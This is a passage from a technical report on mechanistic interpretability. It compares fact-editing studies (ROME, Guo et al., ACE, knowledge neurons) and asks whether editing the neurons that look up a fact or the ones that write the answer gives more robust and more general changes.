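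They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8b. For Counterfact, they found the lookup MLPs in two steps. They first used path patching to find components with large direct effects on the answer's logit, which they treated as the extraction mechanism. Then they patched the paths from MLPs to these components and chose the MLPs that most affected the answer through them. In this report's terms, they first found writers and then their triggers, but they worked with whole layers rather than neurons.

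For a second set of facts, the sports played by 1,567 athletes, the researchers instead trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the model's internal activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. This shows where the sport becomes readable, but it is weaker evidence of a trigger because it doesn't test whether later components use that information.

The researchers then fine-tuned only the selected components to make the model give new answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned components with the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing, by gradients or at random, and also fine-tuned the whole model. Causal tracing here ranked components throughout the model by their effect on the output, so it could select late components as well as the MLPs at the subject token.

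Guo and colleagues tested the edited models with multiple-choice questions about the same facts. They also retrained the models on the original answers to half of the edited facts and tested whether the old answers to the other half returned. They report that editing the lookup MLPs was the most robust on both tests, while edits chosen by effects on the output were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

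This is better evidence for the chain account than ROME's success, because the researchers predicted which edits would carry over to new prompts and resist retraining. It also narrows the conclusion from Hase and colleagues' study. Causal tracing may be a poor guide to editing, but a method that looks for components acting through the extraction step can still be useful. The comparison with random MLPs matters because editing any MLPs instead of attention heads might have helped.

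### Changing a trigger or a writer

Editing a neuron to change one fact can also change other outputs, depending on which inputs activate the neuron and how later components use what it writes. Suppose a late neuron promotes "basketball" for hundreds of athletes. Changing its write direction to promote "football" could give the wrong answer for all of them. Editing a neuron that responds mainly to one athlete's name would affect fewer people, but perhaps more facts about that athlete, because several later heads may read what it writes. ROME limits how much an edit changes the continuation of "The Space Needle is a" to reduce such damage.

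There is some evidence that facts of the same kind share the neurons that write them. Dai and colleagues erased whole relations from BERT by zeroing the write directions of 20 knowledge neurons that occurred frequently across facts with the same relation. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity by 107% on those facts, but by only 1% on other relations. When *ACE* set the most important 1% of neurons for a kind of fact to zero, accuracy on such facts fell by more than 90%, compared with 8–9% for random neurons. Editing such neurons may be useful for removing a category of knowledge, but it is a risky way to change one fact.

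Another chain might also restore the old answer after a writer edit. Self-repair could compensate for a missing writer, and a different prompt might use other heads to read the unchanged subject token. Guo and colleagues cite work by Patil and colleagues, who recovered the original answers to edited facts from the residual stream and by rewording prompts. The multiple-choice and retraining results also suggest that changing an early step makes recovery harder. But these tests don't identify which components bring the old answer back. Finding a backup chain would require measuring changes in later neurons after the edit.

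The clearest difference may be in whether the consequences of a fact change too. *ACE* gives the example "What country is Mark Trumbo's sport originates from?" (the dataset's wording). To answer it, the model has to get from Trumbo to basketball and from basketball to the USA. If an edit changes his sport to football, the dataset's answer changes to Italy. A late edit that makes the model say "football" when asked for his sport might not produce this new answer, because here the sport has to activate the next step rather than appear in the output. The neurons that represent the sport would be writers for the simple question but triggers for the longer one.

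*ACE* identified the layers with important query neurons and those with important value neurons in GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-8B, then edited both sets of layers. On questions that combine several facts, this was 9.44% more accurate than the best earlier method on GPT-J and 37.46% more accurate on Qwen3-8B. Performance fell by 16.51% without the query-layer edits and by 40.45% without the value-layer edits.

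This supports editing more than one part of the chain. It doesn't show that writers matter more than triggers, because the difference could also reflect how many layers each group contained or how strongly the edits changed them. In a two-step question, a value neuron for the first step may also trigger the second, so the two groups don't correspond exactly to the start and end of the chain. *ACE* may be the only study from 2025 or 2026 that edits the two groups separately. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) proposes a related approach that uses gradients to find the circuit for a particular reasoning problem, then edits that circuit instead of layers fixed in advance.

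Even a successful trigger edit may not change everything that follows from the new fact. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits facts in only one direction. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, a question that asks for the city's landmark needs a separate edit. One would expect this if the edited neurons respond to "Space Needle". A prompt that begins with "Seattle" doesn't activate them in the same way, so it can activate a different chain of neurons that the edit didn't change.
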